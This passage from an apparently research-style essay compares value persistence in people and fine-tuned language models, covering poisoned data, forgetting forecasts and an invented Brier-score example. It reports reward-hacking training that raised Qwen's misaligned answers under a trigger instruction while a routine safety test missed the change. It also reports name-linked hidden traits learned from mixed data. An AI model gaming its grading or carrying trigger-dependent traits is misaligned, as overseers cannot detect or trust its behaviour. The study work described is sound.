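The same thing happened with a harmful trait, though less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, under an instruction that said passing the grading was its only goal. After training on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When these examples were 20% of the data and the rest were normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a routine safety test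 would not have detected the change. The 15.7% figure may be somewhat high because the researchers used the worst point in each run.

Their explanation is that the bad data alone doesn't show which feature goes with the trait. Every list for Michael has both his name and the format of a number task. The model can fit the data most easily by linking German to the number task, which has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, leaving the name as the best remaining explanation. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that appears when a prompt includes the name:

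share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of bad examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean ones resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. The researchers' illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 bad examples alone give a share of .03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones raises it to .76.

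The formula reproduces the rise and fall, but its constants weren't measured, so the close match with 72% isn't evidence for it. For perfectly matched data and a fixed total amount of data, it also puts the peak at about half bad data, higher than the 30% in the experiment. It doesn't explain why a Gemma model learned the German habit from 50,000 or more bad examples with no clean ones. The experiments used small language models, mostly trained with LoRA, so the effect might differ in a full-scale training run.

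The share of bad data can therefore mislead a forecaster in both directions. A dataset that is 30% bad can have a larger effect than one that is entirely bad. Qwen began to learn the German habit from only about 500 bad lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones. Testing the suspicious examples separately could make them look harmless. Average projections can mislead in the same way. If a developer mixed dataset A from the earlier example with four times as much of its honest version, the excess projection would fall from 2.2 to 0.44, even if the mixture taught the model to be dishonest in a particular context.

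A better forecast would also account for what distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones, such as a name, a template or an unusual instruction. In the experiments with number lists, removing the names from all the data reduced German answers to zero in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried. They suggest standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but a developer would first have to notice them.

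## Whether the human predictors hold for models

The table compares only the direction of each factor's effect, because the human and model figures measure persistence differently. A correlation of .65 over 37 years reflects how consistently people kept their rank in a group, while 65% retention of a taught behaviour is the share of a model's answers that still show it.

| Factor | People | Models | Do they agree? |
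|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Political talk helps children learn their parents' party, but children of political homes may drift more later | Extra refusal training adds little persistence, but longer training makes a lost value easier to relearn | Largely |
| Consistency | Parents who share a party pass it on more reliably | Models trained towards one side throughout are harder to flip | Same direction, but the human result concerns transmission and the model result persistence |
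| Timing | Drift from parents peaks between 18 and 26, but age makes no consistent difference on most survey questions | Early exposure helps knowledge last, with mixed results for safety | They measure different things |
| Later exposure | New surroundings can change values, but ordinary life events have little average effect | Opposing data can change values quickly, and so can unrelated data | Yes for opposing influences, no for unrelated ones |

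Consistency is the most promising of the four predictors. Models that Liu and colleagues trained first towards one party and then towards the other were much easier to flip than models whose training began and ended with the same party. In the nearest human evidence on persistence, high-school seniors who agreed with their parents kept their party more steadily until about age 26. Survey error could explain the human result, though, and the consistent models may have been harder to flip partly because they had more training on one side's answers.

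The human and model findings conflict most clearly on unrelated experience. Marriage, unemployment and retirement had no substantive average effect on people's politics, whereas training on code, German news and science questions weakened models' refusals in all six orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried. This may be because marriage changes different people's politics in different directions, while nearly every fine-tuning example trains a model to do what the user asks. People also keep encountering their old concerns while they learn new things. A woman who starts a job in insurance still reads the news and argues with her brother, but a model fine-tuned on insurance claims is trained on nothing else during that time. Fine-tuning that replays earlier data might be a fairer comparison for her new job, and Marek and colleagues found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces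 forgetting.

### Does salience protect a value?

Adults changed their minds on some prominent issues after the signals around them changed. The evidence on people therefore doesn't support the idea that hearing a value often is enough to make it last.

Huang and colleagues trained models on safe responses for different lengths of time. Opposing training quickly returned all the models to about their original safety level. Models trained for longer recovered their safety faster, but they did not lose it any more slowly.

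Stronger preferences may even fluctuate more. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how models' preferences for particular animals changed during fine-tuning on data with no intended preference. Preferences with higher starting probabilities varied more, with correlations of .83 across 40 cases and .87 across 60. Among the 40 cases, a preference that started at 50% would have a standard deviation about 3 percentage points larger than one that started at 10%. Some of this difference is expected because a probability near zero has little room to fall and varies less under random sampling. The result is a reason not to assume that strong preferences are stable, but it doesn't show that strength causes instability.

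Variety may matter more than repetition, since Huang's models lost safety faster when they had learned it from narrow data. The family studies don't show whether this holds for children, because they measured how much parents discussed politics and not how many different situations they covered.

### Are earlier values more durable?

Learning something earlier does not always make it last longer, either. Feng and colleagues found that models retained what they learned from music texts better when pretraining included some of those texts, and they recommend dividing a fixed collection between pretraining and post-training. In a different experiment, safety text protected refusals better when it came after ordinary web text than before it. The Bennington women acquired their politics at about twenty and kept them for half a century.

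Sam and colleagues ran the most direct test for safety, and their account of it is not entirely consistent. In their summary, they report that starting safety data 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining often gave the strongest protection, most clearly after harmless fine-tuning. But when they describe the models fine-tuned on mathematics, they recommend starting at 0% or 20%, so the two passages overlap only at 20%.

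Models trained on the safety data earlier also complied with more harmless requests, and their internal activity separated safe from harmful text more cleanly. Under ordinary sampling, though, the model trained on this data from the beginning was not the safest after pretraining or instruction tuning. Early exposure may therefore teach a model to recognise harm without determining how it responds to a harmful request.

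### Where the analogy fails

People tend to choose surroundings that suit their values, which probably helps those values last. A model lacks this protection because a developer or customer chooses its training data. That makes its values less likely to last, but it also makes changes in them easier to predict than changes in a person's values, because anyone with access to the data can read all of it before the model is trained on it, whereas nobody can see a person's experiences in advance.

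Children also share genes with the parents who teach them. The closest equivalent in models is probably shared starting weights, which make it easier for one model to pass a preference to another through unrelated data. But an experimenter can give the teacher and student models different starting weights, whereas most children are raised by their genetic parents.

The greatest advantage of studying models is that researchers can copy them. They can keep a saved checkpoint as an unchanged baseline and randomly assign its copies to different further training. Researchers who study values in families can do almost nothing like this. Even the best family studies usually compare people who already differed before the experience being studied.

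The human studies have much better samples, however. The Michigan panel started with 1,669 students, whereas all 297 models in Liu's main stability test come from a single base model. Many of the other experiments ran each condition once. Testing one model on a thousand questions can measure that model precisely, but it can't show how much a second training run would differ.

Most of the models were also small by current standards, and larger models could retain trained values better or worse. Marek and colleagues found that limited capacity sets a lower bound on forgetting even when replay data is available, so results from small models might overstate forgetting. But in the experiments on elasticity, larger models lost newly trained behaviour more steeply at first. The tests on Gemini and Claude used far more capable models but covered only a few of the relevant questions.

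### Adapting the three-wave survey

With three interviews, survey researchers can test whether a changed answer lasts or returns to the person's baseline. The test depends on influences between interviews, such as a bad week or an alarming news story, whose effects fade.

If a researcher questions a model with fixed weights three times over several years, its answers can differ only because of random sampling or a change in the wording or context of the question. The first answer would predict the third as well as the second would, as happens with a person whose dispositions are settled. But the model learned nothing between tests, so this result would not show that its values are settled.

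Interviewing three successive checkpoints is a different problem, because researchers can average out nearly all the sampling noise by asking each one the same question many times. Any remaining difference comes from a change in the weights, which stay fixed unless the model is trained further. Further training sometimes reverses an earlier change by accident, depending on the new data.

The nearest counterpart to a passing change is therefore one that brief retraining can undo. Suppose a model gives the honest answer in 80% of test cases, falls to 30% after later training, and returns to 70% after ten reminder examples. It has recovered 40 of the 50 lost points. Some of that could be fresh learning, so a control model that never had the honesty training should get the same ten examples. If the control rises from 30% to 45%, then:

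recovery due to earlier training = (70 − 30) − (45 − 30) = 25 points

The control should start at the same score, as it does here, because the same examples might affect a model that starts at 5% differently. The comparison with people is still only approximate, because a person's mood passes by itself, while the model needs the examples to recover the value. The test therefore measures what training left behind, not whether the value would have returned without those examples.

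### Forecasting what a model will forget

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, an early attempt to forecast forgetting item by item, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected a language model's mistakes one at a time and predicted which of its previously correct answers would become wrong. A correction could affect seemingly unrelated answers. For example, correcting one model's answer to a question about public relations made it misjudge whether two questions about losing weight meant the same thing.

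The forecasts were scored with F1, which runs up to 100 and is higher when a method finds more of the forgotten examples with fewer false alarms. For the model BART0, a simple rule scored 55.8 by flagging examples the model had often forgotten before. A method that also compared the old example with the new correction scored 67.2. For the larger FLAN-T5 models, that method beat the simple rule by only about two to five points, so an example's own record of being forgotten provided much of the predictive power.

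The forecasts were still useful. When the researchers corrected a series of errors in BART0, its accuracy on old examples dropped by 9.3%. Replaying random old examples reduced the drop to 5.8%, and replaying the examples flagged by the best forecasting method reduced it to 1.6%.

A follow-up suggests that this fragility is quite general. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks and measured the damage to about 140,000 documents. They approximated it with:

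forgetting ≈ disruptiveness of the task × fragility of the document

This product explained more than half of the variation. Similarity between the new task and the old document explained almost none, with absolute correlations below .1, which is more evidence that the topic of fine-tuning data is a poor guide to its effects. However, forecasting the damage from a new task required first fine-tuning on it, at least briefly, and measuring what happened to 30 documents. Forgetting was also harder to approximate in newer model families.

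Nadaf found a similar pattern in a Qwen model's leaning towards misaligned answers, which is closer to a value. A measurement based on the first training step predicted which groups of prompts would show the largest shift in this leaning over a full pass through the data. The relationship was fully established by step 20. But a measurement for one dataset predicted the shifts caused by another nearly as well, so it mostly reflected how easily the leaning shifts on particular prompts.

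If some values are also more fragile than others in general, how much a value changed under earlier fine-tuning might be a better predictor of whether it will persist than how the model acquired it. To be useful, a theory about salience or timing would have to improve on predictions made from those earlier changes.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, attempted something more ambitious: an upper limit on the chance that a model forgets a given fact. They tracked each fact's margin:

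margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(strongest wrong answer)

In one study, researchers changed the weights slightly during a trial run and measured how the margins responded. These measurements predicted the effects of other small changes almost perfectly, with correlations of .974 to .998. But five preregistered predictions of actual forgetting all failed. In one model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any used to check the method.

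So they tried to identify facts that were safe from forgetting. One of their rules certifies a fact if its sensitivity to nudges changes during a trial run by less than the smallest gap between its margin and the danger line, and if its calculated chance of being forgotten is below 5%. The limit held in all 112 conditions, and the model never forgot a certified fact in 34,256 checks. But the rule certified only 24% of the eligible facts, and the model also retained most of the facts whose sensitivity changed too much to qualify.

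The method also takes a lot of compute. For runs of 40 steps, the measurements use as much compute as 38 ordinary training runs. Repeating the fine-tuning 59 times without losing a fact would give similar assurance about that fact. Researchers could define a margin between an honest and a dishonest answer in the same way, but Su and Zhang tested only facts, and a choice between four options is much narrower than honesty in conversation.

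None of these methods predicts how much of a deliberately taught value will remain. Chen and colleagues come closest by forecasting whether fine-tuning will make a model more deceptive, more flattering or worse in 14 other ways. Their forecasts cover the growth of bad tendencies rather than the survival of good ones, although the two overlap. They found that ranking the cases only by a model's rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning was slightly less accurate than guessing. Asking models to forecast their own changes did no better. Both results support the view that present behaviour is not enough for a forecast.

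Chen's team tested their method on held-out models and datasets, but not on new kinds of misbehaviour. The method relies partly on how often each kind has emerged before, so it would need changes to handle a kind with no such record. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also addresses unintended changes, but its aim is to have models explain them after fine-tuning.

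### An illustrative forecast

This example is invented, and its probabilities are judgements, not estimates from a fitted model. A developer has taught one model two traits. The model admits its own mistakes, which midtraining documents, SFT examples and preference data all encouraged. It also declines to take sides in politics, but SFT had trained it to take sides, and only a final round of DPO taught it to stop. An insurer will now fine-tune the model on 5,000 claim summaries, without replaying earlier training data. For each trait, what is the chance that at least half of the original training's effect will remain?

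A forecaster who ignored the traits' histories might say 60% for both. Published results fall both above and below 50%. One of the models that Bhatia and colleagues tested kept 55% to 74% of what SFT had taught it about immigration after training on ordinary preference data. Unrelated fine-tuning left 12% of another trained behaviour, or 61% when supporting documents had come first.

The histories are a reason to set the two forecasts further apart. On average across Liu's longer training paths, models with a consistent history changed about 27% of their answers under opposing training, compared with about 72% for models that had switched sides. The gap could be smaller here because the insurer's data doesn't oppose either trait and Liu's models had mostly learned to answer a questionnaire. A reasonable forecast might be 80% for admitting mistakes and 40% for political neutrality.

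The Brier score can measure how accurate these numbers are. An outcome counts as 1 if the trait lasts and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast (mistakes, neutrality) | Score if only admitting mistakes lasts | Score if only neutrality lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Using history (80%, 40%) | .10 | .50 |
| Ignoring history (60%, 60%) | .26 | .26 |
| Nothing will change (100%, 100%) | .50 | .50 |

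In the first case, the history-based forecast scores ((.8 − 1)² + (.4 − 0)²) / 2 = .10. But two traits are too few to tell whether history helps, since one unexpected outcome would reverse the ranking.

A proper test needs traits that played no part in choosing the probabilities. The forecaster would fix the forecasting rule using one set of traits, write down forecasts for a new set, and only then fine-tune the model. Closely related traits, such as admitting mistakes and admitting uncertainty, should stay in the same set so that the new set doesn't repeat traits already used to make the rule. The developer should also randomly choose which traits get a consistent history. Otherwise the consistent ones might last only because they were more stable to begin with.

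The number of traits matters more than the number of test questions. Suppose the 80% and 40% forecasts are exactly right, and half of the new traits have each kind of history. The history-based forecasts would then score .20 on average, while forecasting 60% for every trait would score .24. That .04 advantage would reach twice its standard error only with about 80 independent traits.
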